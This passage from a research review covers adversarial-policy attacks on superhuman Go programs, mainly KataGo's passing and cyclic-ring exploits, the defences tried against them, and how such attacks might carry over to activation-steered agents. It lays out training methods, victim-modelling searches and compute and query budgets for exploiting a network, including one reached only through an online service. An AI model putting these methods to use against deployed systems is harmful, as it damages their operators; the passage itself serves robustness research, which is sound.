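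In self-play, a single network chooses the moves for both sides and learns from both. Wang and colleagues use a variant they call victim-play, in which an adversary plays against a victim, KataGo, and only the adversary learns. The adversary's network trains only on positions where it is the adversary's turn, because training on the victim's turns as well would teach the network to imitate KataGo rather than exploit it.

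The adversary started from random weights because the attacker cannot see the victim's. A random start also makes it more likely to explore strange strategies than to become a slightly better version of KataGo. Its network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with the victim's 40, and needed about one forty-eighth as much computation to evaluate a position.

A random network loses almost every game against KataGo, so it would learn very little from the results alone. KataGo's extra heads helped, because the network can learn something about Go by predicting who will own each point of the board, even in a lost game. A curriculum of gradually stronger victims also helped, and was possible because KataGo's whole training history is public.

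The longer of the two curricula had 28 stages. The adversary first faced an early, weak KataGo network that played without search, and moved on to a later network whenever it won more than half of its games. After the adversary reached the strongest network, the victim's search effort roughly doubled at each stage, up to 131,072 visits. In nearly all of these later stages, the adversary had to win 75 percent of its games to advance.

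### A search that expects the victim's mistakes

The adversary searches before each move, but ordinary tree search is poor at setting traps because it predicts the opponent's replies with the adversary's own network. Suppose a move wins if the victim replies wrongly and loses if it replies correctly. A search that assumes the correct reply will reject the move. But if this victim replies wrongly 95 percent of the time, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the move has an average value of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90.

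Wang and colleagues therefore used the victim's network to choose the victim's replies in the search tree. On the adversary's turns, the search picks a move with the PUCT formula, using the adversary's policy and value heads. On the victim's turns, it runs the victim's network on the position and samples a reply from the policy head's probabilities. The averages that guide the search include the adversary's evaluations only for positions where the adversary is to move, which are the positions its network trained on.

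Sampling from the policy head accurately models a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates one that searches. A second variant runs the victim's full search whenever it is the victim's turn in the adversary's tree. This predicts the victim much better but multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. To choose one move against a victim with 4,096 visits, an adversary that examines 600 positions per move would need about 2.5 million evaluations of the victim's network. Wang and colleagues trained their adversaries with the sampling variant and used full simulation to study how much an adversary gains from better predictions.

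### The passing exploit

The first adversary trained only against victims without search. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time. Its training took about 92,000 games and 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

The exploit relies on how a game of Go ends. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Human players then agree on which stones are beyond rescue and remove them before counting. The computer rules used here have no such discussion, and an area containing stray enemy stones generally earns no points. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through the large area KataGo controlled. KataGo could have captured these stones, but it passed. The adversary passed too, and won on points because its corner counted and most of KataGo's area did not.

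In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5 percent every time. The network predicted a win by an average of 134.5 points, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86. The adversary's value head predicted the adversary's win rate almost exactly, so the positions are not inherently hard for a network to judge. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged them because they look very different from the games it had trained on.

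KataGo was probably not just following human custom when it passed in a game it had clearly won, because its optional settings for playing like a human were switched off and the rules were a common variant in its training.

A little search stopped the exploit. The adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent when KataGo used 8 visits. At 32 visits, the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo, even with the more accurate prediction method.

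### The patch

Wang and colleagues then fixed the weakness by hand with a rule that forbids KataGo from passing until further play cannot change the result. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program.

The patch had little effect on ordinary strength. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. The patch may have slightly reduced its strength, but a developer who saw only these matches would have little reason to suspect a serious weakness.

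The patch had created a new weakness. In some local standoffs in Go, called seki, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should leave the area alone. If no useful moves remain elsewhere, a player should pass. The patched program could not pass, so it moved in the standoff and lost its stones. Wang and colleagues discovered this when they trained an adversary that started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights. The adversary consistently beat the patched program by setting up such standoffs, but lost to the original program.

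### The cyclic attack

The same attack, started from random weights against the patched program, exposed a different weakness, which the original program also had. The resulting adversary wins by capturing a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. The table shows its results at 600 visits per move.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
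| Patched | no search | 1,048 | 100 |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7 |
| Original | no search | 1,000 | 100 |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72 |

The last two rows are based on only 50 games each. A 95 percent confidence interval for the final result runs from about 58 to 84 percent. KataGo's largest searches also had to run on many parallel threads, which tends to weaken play slightly at a given number of visits. Still, the adversary won most games against a program that would need more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

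Training this adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo, far more than the first adversary needed. It played fewer than 2 percent as many games as KataGo had, but the later games took a lot of computation because of the victim's searches. The adversary already won 64.6 percent of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits after using 4.7 percent as much computation as KataGo's training, and it won 94 percent after using 7.6 percent as much.

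### What a cyclic capture looks like

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the group stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point. When the opponent fills the last of these points, the whole group comes off the board.

In a cyclic capture, the adversary first places a small cluster of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a closed ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, leaving it between enemy stones on both sides. If the ring cannot break out, capture some of the stones around it or make a safe space of its own, the adversary fills the remaining empty points and removes the entire ring, which usually decides the game.

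A Go expert among the researchers analysed one such game, in which KataGo used 1,600 visits. KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90 percent before move 10, and a strong human would also have considered its position much better. The adversary began forming the inner cluster on move 20 and the outer wall on move 74, then took more than 100 moves to close the wall. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that, in the expert's view, even a player with only a few months' experience might have found.

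In most of these games, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99 percent until shortly before the end, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that such programs have trouble judging groups that loop around and connect to themselves. These groups are very rare in normal games, so the programs get little practice with them in self-play.

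Around 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating KataGo when KataGo played without search, by trapping large groups of various shapes that were about to run out of empty points. This almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps on, the adversary mostly used rings, but it still struggled against search until nearly 500 million. The main change after that seems to have been in timing. The later adversary got KataGo to make its decisive mistake further ahead of the capture, when a search is less likely to see the consequences. In 25 sampled wins by an earlier version against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 wins by the final version against KataGo at 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves.

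More search helps in many of these positions. In each of ten games that KataGo had lost to the earlier adversary, the expert found the last position where KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 visits, KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten positions, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. But in five positions from the final adversary's games against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo did not find a winning move even with a billion visits. This resembles the earlier example in which distorted value estimates kept the search away from a good move no matter how long it ran.

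### Winning without playing well

Wang and colleagues tested their adversaries against weak humans to check that the adversaries were exploiting KataGo rather than playing better Go. A novice from the research team beat both adversaries, winning the two reported games against the cyclic one by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The researchers also put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of around 17 kyu, a novice level.

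The adversary had one disadvantage against humans because its search used KataGo's policy head to predict their moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that modeling humans correctly would have helped much, because the adversary does poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

Bad play alone is not enough to beat KataGo. The best of the simple scripted strategies tested, which included playing random moves near the edge of the board and mirroring KataGo's moves, won 45 percent of games against the unpatched program when KataGo played Black without search. None did well once KataGo used 4 visits, or against the patched version.

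A steered agent would need the same test, because an edit may simply make the agent weaker. An ordinary strong program would then beat it more often without exploiting any particular blind spot.

### The same approach against AlphaZero

The Go attack in *Approximate Exploitability* reached win rates of around 90 percent. It resembles the sampling variant because the adversary's search predicted the victim's replies from the policy head alone. The victims were private reproductions of AlphaZero, and the adversary trained for only 100,000 steps, an eighth as many as the original AlphaZero.

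These results are less striking than the attack on KataGo, partly because it is unclear how strong the victim was. It had never played a human or KataGo, so Wang and colleagues compared it indirectly through other programs. Their estimates range from about the level of the world's 300th-best player to slightly better than the best human. The conference paper also does not explain how the adversary won or report whether it could beat other opponents. The adversary may have exploited a specific weakness like the one in KataGo, but the win rate alone does not show this.

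For chess, the paper reports only a much easier test, in which the learner played against an opponent that chose random legal moves. The learner reached 90 percent of the best possible score, compared with 100 percent in Go. Any competent chess player should beat such an opponent almost every time, so the learner was probably still some way from a best response.

### How well the adversary must predict the victim

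An edit changes some of the victim's replies, so whether an attack on a steered agent succeeds may depend on how accurately the attacker needs to predict those replies. Wang and colleagues measured this for KataGo by comparing their two search variants.

The passing exploit worked much better when the adversary predicted KataGo's moves more accurately. With KataGo at 8 visits, it won 15 percent of games when it sampled predictions from KataGo's policy head and 88 percent when it simulated the full search. But at 16 visits, its win rate with full simulation fell to 8 percent.

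For the cyclic attack, full simulation helped less as the adversary improved. An earlier version of the adversary won all its test games with full simulation, but with a variant of sampling it won fewer as KataGo searched more. The final version did so well with sampling that full simulation did not improve its results at up to 128 victim visits, the most tested in that comparison.

The final version of the adversary still loses some games because of wrong predictions. It lost 9 of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, and in 5 of those it had reached a winning position before making a mistake. Expert analysis of other lost games shows that the adversary can delay a capture because its search predicts that KataGo will leave the ring undefended. KataGo searches further than the prediction assumes, so it defends the ring before the adversary can capture it.

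Wang and colleagues returned to the 5 winning positions and let the adversary simulate some of KataGo's search. The adversary found the right move in 2 positions with 10 simulated visits, 3 with 100, 4 with 10,000 and all 5 with 100,000. Even a rough simulation of the victim's search can therefore be useful. The adversary's win rate stopped improving beyond 600 visits of its own, so searching more itself was no substitute for simulating the victim's search.

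### Attacking a steered agent

None of these experiments involved a steered victim, so we can only infer how the attack would work against one. That would depend mainly on what the attacker can run.

If the attacker can run the steered network, the procedure stays the same. The victim plays the training games with the edit switched on, and the adversary's search gets the victim's replies from the edited policy head. The attack uses only the network's outputs, so it works the same way whether a weakness comes from the weights or from a vector added to the activations.

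The attacker would need to adapt only the early stages of the curriculum, because a steering vector is specific to one layer of one network and may not have the right length for an earlier, smaller checkpoint. The attacker could train against unsteered checkpoints first and switch to the steered network at the end, or start with weak steering and gradually strengthen it. It is unclear which would work better.

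An attacker might also play against the steered agent, perhaps through an online service, but be able to run only the public, unsteered network. The adversary would then train against the steered agent itself, but its search would mispredict some of the agent's replies. The sampling variant had a similar problem with victims that searched, yet the cyclic adversary still won 95.7 percent of its games at 4,096 visits. This suggests that an attack can succeed despite moderate prediction errors. The number of games needed may be a bigger obstacle, since the cyclic adversary played about a million in training.

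The attacker could also improve the predictions. Wang and colleagues propose further training a copy of the victim's network to predict the victim's moves. For opponents that return only a move, Timbers and colleagues suggest training a substitute network. They note that a poor substitute weakens the attack, but any wins still count. Since most edits leave many of the agent's moves unchanged, the public network would probably be a good starting point for the substitute.

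The attack is hardest if the attacker can neither run the steered network nor play against it before the match. The adversary then has to train entirely against the unsteered agent, so its traps rely on that agent's replies. Suppose a trap needs six particular replies. If the unsteered agent makes each with 95 percent probability, the trap works 74 percent of the time. If steering lowers each probability to 85 percent, the trap works only 38 percent of the time. Steering could also make the expected replies more likely, which would help the attacker. This calculation ignores that the adversary searches again after every move, so it may recover from an unexpected reply.

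Adversaries can be specific to the network they trained against. As the passing adversary continued to train against the strongest KataGo network, its win rate against an earlier one fell to about 22 percent. The cyclic adversary won only a few percent of its games against two other Go programs. A steered agent has the same weights as its original, so it should usually be more similar to that original than these victims were to the network the adversary trained against. To test how well the attack still works after steering, an experimenter could run the existing cyclic adversary against KataGo with a steering vector switched on, first letting the adversary predict replies with the unsteered network and then with the steered one.

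## How quickly opponents adapt to a changed agent

After Wang and colleagues published the cyclic attack, KataGo's developer retrained the network to resist it, and a research team later tried stronger defences. None of these changes involved steering. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) measured how much training an adversary needed to beat each changed version. Every version lost to a new adversary, usually one with far less training than the victim.

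They measure training compute in V100 GPU-days, the work that one V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, does in a day. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked took about 21,700 GPU-days to train, and the original cyclic adversary took about 2,200, or 10 percent as much. This is lower than Wang and colleagues' estimate of 14 percent, mainly because the newer estimate assigns more compute to KataGo's later training.

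### Training on cyclic positions

Since December 2022, KataGo has started some of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack is under way. The share was 0.08 percent at first and grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more such positions. The original adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps, and it eventually reached zero.

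Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary by continuing its training against the defended network. They report that this raised its win rate from 0 to 92 percent with 8 percent of the compute used to train the defended agent. They give the 92 percent figure without saying how much the victim searched, which matters because their adversaries won less often when the victim searched more.

One of these adversaries trained first against a KataGo network from August 2023, then against newer releases over several months. Against the December 2023 network, which is superhuman at 64 visits, it won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. It also beat earlier networks of the same design, back to March 2023. Nearly a year of further KataGo training, which included older cyclic positions, had not stopped this version of the attack.

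Another adversary found a new weakness. It started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. In a local fight, it gets KataGo to give up two stones unnecessarily, and KataGo then needs to capture one stone back. Go's superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, makes the recapture illegal, so an adversary group that looked dead survives. This "gift" attack won 91 percent of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits.

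In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, KataGo's developer reported that the network's outputs in these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes, so neither the policy head nor the value head detects the danger. The same shape is common and usually harmless in normal games, where players place the stones in a different order. The mistake becomes visible after only two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than cyclic mistakes.

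In February 2024, the developer added positions from both adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen to 3 percent at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned another cyclic adversary for 293 GPU-days. This one builds a larger, oblong ring. It beat the May network in 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536 visits, and its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

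### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried a heavier defence, in which they trained the victim to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the new victim, and repeated this nine times. The victim played 18 percent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. With at least 16 visits, it usually learned to beat the adversary it had just trained against, though it rarely won every game.

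The final victim beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth adversary, trained against that victim, won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. Every adversary used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A human who can defend against one version can probably defend against all of them, but the victim had to learn many of them separately.

KataGo's developer thinks this is because there are so many kinds of cyclic fight. The ring may have a large safe space, a small one or none. The stones inside it may be alive or dead, and the groups around it may have more or fewer empty points. Each adversary learns to use one or two combinations, somewhat arbitrarily, and its training does little to push it towards others once it wins. A defence against the known attack therefore leaves many similar attacks available.

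The ninth adversary descended from adversaries trained against every earlier version of the victim, an advantage most attackers would lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a separate adversary that met only the original network and the final victim. It started from the same early version as the gift adversary but still learned a cyclic attack. After about 500 GPU-days in total, it won more than 60 percent of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit undefended KataGo. It reached 81 percent at 512 visits using just under 5 percent of the victim's compute, but it won only 4 percent at 4,096 visits, and its progress stalled.

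Another adversary started from the finished cyclic adversary and needed only 211 more GPU-days of training to win 91 percent of games at 512 visits. It too did poorly at 4,096 visits. The defence therefore protected considerably against these two adversaries when the victim searched deeply, though the ninth adversary shows that deep search was not enough in general.

The adversaries used 600 visits per move, slightly more than a victim with 512, but the extra search does not explain their wins, because the gift adversary and the two separately trained ones still won between 13 and 29 percent of games without any search. The defence also weakened the victim's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original network won 66 percent of games against the defended one.

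### Replacing the whole architecture

KataGo's developer suggested that the cyclic weakness might come from convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring points. Such layers could learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, whose layers can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that, after 563 GPU-days of training, the program played at about the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits.

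The original cyclic adversary won 2.5 percent of games against the new program at 512 visits without further training. After 409 GPU-days of fine-tuning, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. A convolutional network trained as a control was also highly vulnerable to the fine-tuned adversary, so the attack does not depend on the transformer.

The table lists the attacks on changed agents. "New training" is the fine-tuning in GPU-days. The last column is the adversary's total training compute, including that of the networks it started from, as a percentage of the victim's. A dash means no figure is given for that search effort.

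| Victim | Adversary | Wins at 512 visits (%) | Wins at 4,096 (%) | Wins at 65,536 (%) | New training | Total cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91 | – | – | 1,697 | 6 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65 | 27 | 1,098 | 13 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | – | 75 | 56 | 293 | 9 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | – | 59 | 42 | 1,005 | 26 |
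| After nine rounds | Separate, early start | 81 | 4 | – | 1,237 | 5 |
| After nine rounds | Separate, later start | 91 | 5 | – | 211 | 9 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78 | 409 | 467 |

The percentages in the last column make most of the attacks appear to need little compute because most of the victim's compute went to ordinary Go training. The transformer is the exception, since it received much less training than the original adversary.

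Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days used to retrain the victim. The compute for the first separate adversary was less than 5 percent of the victim's total, but about five times that of all nine rounds of defensive retraining. The comparison with retraining is more relevant to steering, because the developer of a steered agent also starts from a finished network.

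### KataGo since 2024

No published study appears to have trained an adversary against KataGo's networks from after May 2024, so it is unclear how well the current networks resist attack. KataGo's release notes from May 2026 list experimental support for training transformers. In the summer of 2026, the Go analysis service AI Sensei reported in *Transformers are here* that KataGo's new transformer networks analyse games better at nearly the same speed and misread fewer complicated fights. Neither source reports a test against cyclic attacks.

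Reading ordinary fights better may help somewhat, but the earlier transformer experiment gives little reason to expect the weakness to disappear. Tseng and colleagues also cite a network with both convolutional and transformer layers that handled a set of cyclic positions better than a purely convolutional one but was still vulnerable. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with KataGo's creator that was online in August 2026, includes circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

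### Reusing an existing attack

An attacker can avoid most of the work by using an adversary that someone else has trained. According to *Transfer*, a page on the website for the KataGo attacks, the original cyclic adversary won 3.5 percent of games against ELF OpenGo at 80,000 rollouts per move and 6.1 percent against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits, though it had never trained against either program. At 3.5 percent, an attacker would need about 29 games on average to get a win. That rate is too low to rely on in a single match, but a novice-level player would normally win almost no games against programs this strong.

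Transfer can also work much better. The ninth adversary from the nine-round experiment won 66 percent of games against the December 2023 KataGo network at 256 visits and 36 percent at 4,096, again without having trained against it. An adversary trained against the December network won only 5 percent against the victim of the nine rounds. Training against a better-defended victim may have produced a more general attack, but one pair of networks is not enough to establish this.

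Humans can copy the attacks too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on both research teams, studied the original adversary's games and then played without computer help. *Human games*, on the same website, reports that he exploited the strongest bot available on the KGS Go server in 14 of 15 games. He also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits and beat a version of KataGo that used 100,000 visits.

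Pelrine later tried the new attacks, mostly on the December 2023 network. He succeeded with the larger ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The other cyclic attack took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, because it needs a precise arrangement of stones. The gift attack worked only when KataGo used a single visit. With more visits, the attack requires KataGo to search the local fight enough to give up the stones but not enough to find what follows, and he could not control this balance as precisely as the adversary did.

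These attempts were quick because a trained adversary had already found the weakness and its games were available to study, so they do not measure how long a person would need to find one unaided. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* describes a more ordinary kind of adaptation. In July 2026, Shin, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a match to KataGo, changed his opening, and won the second game two days later. He started with two extra stones and an estimated 99 percent chance of winning, so the result is weak evidence about exploiting a blind spot.

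### Searching for inconsistent evaluations

Researchers can look for an agent's mistakes without training an opponent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests Leela Chess Zero on pairs of positions that it should evaluate equally. For example, rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights does not change who is winning. A large difference between the two evaluations proves that at least one is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

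Evaluations ranged from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and Leela searched 400 positions for each. In a test of 200,000 randomly generated positions, rotating or reflecting the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent of cases. Another test used 400,000 positions from real games and compared Leela's evaluations before and after its recommended move. The two should be nearly the same, but they differed by more than 0.5 in 0.03 percent of cases. In one master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. The move was a blunder, and Leela's estimate fell to zero once Black had played it.

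Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of these failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that produce the largest disagreements. When Leela searched 1,600 positions, random sampling found differences above 0.75 in 0.01 percent of cases, while three runs of the genetic algorithm found them in 0.08 to 0.2 percent.

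Testing random positions takes much less computation than training an adversary. Each position, with its seven rotations and reflections, takes about 3,200 network evaluations at the 400-position setting. At a failure rate of 0.09 percent, an attacker would need about 3.6 million evaluations to find one difference above 0.5.

But the attacker would also need a way to reach the misjudged position. Few opponents could force a strong engine into a random position without pawns, and the engine might still find the right move there. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a more general search method that also needs no training and looks for situations in which an agent does badly. An opponent would still have to bring those situations about.

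Running the same checks with the edit on and off could show whether steering adds errors. An opponent could also start an adversary's training games from positions where the steered agent fails, much as KataGo's developer starts some self-play games from cyclic positions. Neither approach appears to have been tried.

### What carries over to steering

The defended versions of KataGo are the closest measured case of an agent that changed after an attack became known, but their developers changed them to remove a weakness, which a vector that makes KataGo play more aggressively is not meant to do. The weakness to cyclic attacks survived a year of retraining and a complete change of architecture, so adding a constant to one layer would remove it only by luck. If the unsteered network is open to these attacks, the steered one probably is too, and the existing adversary might beat it without further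 training.

Steering could still disrupt a particular adversary. The gift adversary won no games against the original KataGo network, even at 4 visits. KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudge the positions this adversary creates, so it apparently failed because its way of reaching those positions worked only on newer networks. If a steering vector changed enough of the agent's replies to have a similar effect, the attacker would need to fine-tune the adversary but would not have to find a new weakness.

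Steering usually changes an agent much less than months of retraining do, so making a known attack work again after steering may take no more effort than beating a defended network.

They are a much poorer guide to how long it takes to find a weakness that the edit itself creates. The gift attack is the only clearly new exploit in these experiments, and it took 1,697 GPU-days of new training, compared with 293 for the larger ring. The two adversaries had different victims and starting points, so the ratio is only suggestive. Another adversary started from the same early version as the gift adversary but found a cyclic attack again. An adversary trained against a steered KataGo might likewise find the old weakness first and never find a new one.

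The developer can also change a steered agent much faster than an attacker can train. Sandmann and colleagues computed each of their chess vectors from 10,000 positions, while even the shortest fine-tuning run against KataGo took 211 GPU-days. Switching vectors would help only if an attack on one vector failed against the next.

### Games, queries and GPU-days

An opponent exploiting a known weakness may need no games to adapt if an existing adversary still works, while an expert who has studied the attack may need up to a few dozen. Training an adversary takes far more games. The 293-GPU-day run lasted 213 million training steps and used about 250,000 recorded positions per million steps, or roughly 53 million of the adversary's moves. At 150 recorded moves per game, the adversary would have played about 350,000 games.

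About 300 of the adversary's 600 visits per move run the victim's network, which implies some 16 billion queries over the whole run, not counting the victim's own searches. These estimates are rough, but with so many queries, how quickly an attacker can adapt depends heavily on access to the network. An attacker with a copy of the steered network can spread the work over many chips. With 100 V100s running at full efficiency, 293 GPU-days of work take about three days. Newer chips are faster still. An A100 does the work of about three V100s, by the researchers' conversion.

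The time an opponent needs to adapt is hard to predict. In the nine-round experiment, adapting to a new version of the victim took between 238 and 1,195 GPU-days, and some adversaries still performed poorly when training ended. The original adversary made little progress against deep search for several hundred GPU-days before it began to succeed. An attacker whose training has stalled therefore cannot tell whether more training will help.

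An attacker who can reach the steered network only through an online service is limited by the query rate. At 1,000 queries per second, 16 billion queries would take about six months, so the attacker would probably have to rely mostly on the public network or reuse an existing attack.

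## Whether an edit adds weaknesses or exposes old ones

A steered agent may lose to an adaptive opponent because of the edit or because of a weakness it already had. This ambiguity arises in practice with KataGo, because the original cyclic adversary already beats the unedited program. An edit could create a blind spot, make an existing one easier to reach, or have no meaningful effect. It could also protect the agent, either by defeating an attack tailored to the original agent or by repairing the blind spot itself.

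Suppose an adversary aims for one kind of position. Let r be the share of games in which it gets there, t the share of those games that it wins, and s the share that it wins when it doesn't get there. Its overall win rate is

W = r t + (1 − r) s

The adversaries trained against KataGo otherwise play like novices, so s is close to zero and W is roughly r times t. Suppose one of them reaches its position in 60 percent of games against the original agent but wins only 10 percent of those, or 6 percent of all games. If an edit makes the agent misjudge the position and t rises to 90 percent, the adversary wins 54 percent of all games. Now suppose it reaches its position in only 10 percent of games but wins 60 percent of those, which is again 6 percent of all games. If an edit doesn't change the agent's judgement but raises r to 90 percent, the total also rises to 54 percent. Because the win rates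 are identical, an experimenter has to look at the positions to tell the two edits apart.

### A new blind spot

A steering vector could make a chess agent give less weight to its opponent's threats. In a hypothetical game, the opponent offers a pawn that the agent's queen can take. The original agent declines because a quiet reply would trap the queen, but the steered agent takes the pawn and loses the queen. If opponents can set up this bait in many games, the edit has added a weakness.

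Experiments support only parts of this account. The best steering vector in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* made Leela fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved, but nobody has shown that those puzzles share a feature an opponent could target. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early is a complete example of a change that created a weakness, because it forced the program to ruin its own position in local standoffs. But search could not override that rule, whereas it can often override a bad preference in the policy head.

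Search also limits which baits would work. An agent that examines the quiet reply and evaluates the trapped queen correctly will leave the pawn alone. Wang and colleagues found that successful attacks on KataGo at 4,096 visits seemed to need at least three moves between the program's last chance to save itself and the capture. A bait that leads to a loss in fewer moves would probably fool only an agent that searches very little. To fool a deep search, the edit would have to make the value head misjudge a whole class of positions, and no published experiment has tested for this effect.

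### An old blind spot that is easier to reach

A blind spot does no harm if opponents cannot reach a position that triggers it. Wang and colleagues constructed a board on which Black wins with a simple strategy. Whenever White plays between two of Black's groups, Black connects them, and eventually captures a large white group. KataGo, playing both sides, loses 40 percent of these games as Black. The position looks nothing like a normal game and would be very hard for an opponent to reach. An edit that changes what the agent builds, or which moves it answers, also changes which of its existing mistakes an opponent can exploit.

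The best evidence that playing style matters in this way comes from an early KataGo checkpoint. Partway through its training, the cyclic adversary began to beat the newest KataGo network playing without search, but won less often against the early checkpoint. At this stage the adversary gave up most of the board and surrounded a large KataGo group with stones that KataGo could capture immediately. The early checkpoint often captured these stones, even when other moves were worth more points, and this happened to save the group. The newer network more often played elsewhere and lost the group.

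The Go expert who analysed the games doubted that the early checkpoint was any better at recognising the danger, because it still lost a fair number of games. Tseng and colleagues describe the same kind of protection in human beginners, who rush to capture stones that cannot escape anyway. The habit wastes moves but can spoil an attack, and players lose the protection when they learn the captures are unnecessary.

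An edit could remove a cautious habit in the same way. If a vector made KataGo play fewer moves for safety when ahead, adversaries might win more often even if the network misjudged no more positions than before. An aggressive vector seems especially likely to do this, though the evidence is weak. The explanation for the early checkpoint is the expert's hypothesis, based on five sampled games against each victim at each stage of training.

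This effect can only be small in the cyclic attack on the original KataGo. In all ten of the adversary's losses that the expert examined, the adversary had formed a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, so r was already close to 1. An edit could make more difference to attacks that need a precise arrangement of stones, or to networks trained to avoid the usual rings.

### No practical difference

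The cyclic adversary wins 97.3 percent of its games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. No edit can raise that by more than 2.7 percentage points, so an experiment at this setting would show little or no added weakness whatever the edit did. Comparing the edited agent with the original is informative only if the original wins a reasonable share of its games. The adversary's win rate falls to 72 percent when KataGo uses 10 million visits, but those games are very slow. KataGo's May 2024 network is a better choice because the strongest published attack on it wins 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

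A new blind spot created by steering may make no practical difference while an easier attack exists. Wang and colleagues found the cyclic weakness only after they had blocked the passing exploit, which took far less computation to find. A blind spot created by steering could likewise go unnoticed until a developer fixes the cyclic weakness, and then become important.

### A broken attack

An edit can also make an existing attack fail without correcting the agent's bad judgement. The adversary may have learned to handle only a narrow range of replies, and the steered agent may reply differently.

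Wang and colleagues continued training the cyclic adversary against newer KataGo networks, and its win rate against the original network fell from 97.3 to 55.8 percent. The original network had not changed, and the adversary still won by capturing rings, but it had adjusted its attack to different opponents. A drop of 40 percentage points against a steered agent would therefore be weak evidence that the edit had repaired anything. If briefly training the adversary against the steered agent restores its win rate, the edit disrupted the attack without removing the weakness.

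### KataGo's activations on ring-shaped groups

A true repair would make the network judge rings correctly. Wang and colleagues looked in KataGo's activations for the source of the misjudgement, and their work gives some idea of whether steering could make such a repair.

They made pairs of nearly identical boards, with a ring of stones closed on one board and broken on the other. To break a ring, they changed the colour of one or two stones or moved a stone by one point. This left the best move and the safety of every group the same, and changed the score by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two boards very differently. In two of the pairs the ring was doomed, and in a third it was safe. In a fourth pair, used as a control, the ring was already broken on both boards.

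The researchers ran the network on these boards without search and compared its activations layer by layer. At layer 26 of about 40, two of the 256 channels, labelled M4 and K15, differed strongly between the closed and the broken ring. The difference covered the whole board, was fainter when the ring was safe, and disappeared in the control pair. Earlier layers had no comparable pattern.

A second comparison pointed to the same channels. Wang and colleagues ran a ring position through nine versions of KataGo, including two that had trained on cyclic positions. The retrained networks differed from the original much more than ordinary training would explain. In layer 26, retraining changed the activations in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

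Repair by steering looks possible, because the difference is concentrated in a few channels and changing a single channel in Leela Zero altered its judgement of ladders. Wang and colleagues suggest targeted interventions on the two channels but did not try any. They found only a correlation between the channels and the misjudgement, so it is unclear whether changing the channels would correct it.

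The channels may carry the result of the mistake rather than cause it. Their sign depended on whose turn it was, and the difference spread over the whole board, as it would for an overall estimate of who is winning. Such an estimate would also differ less when the ring is safe, because the same player is ahead on both boards. This interpretation is an inference, but Wang and colleagues also doubt that the two channels are the root of the problem, because the retrained networks began to diverge from the original well before layer 26, especially around layers 21 and 22.

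A constant steering vector would face further difficulties even if the channels do affect the judgement:

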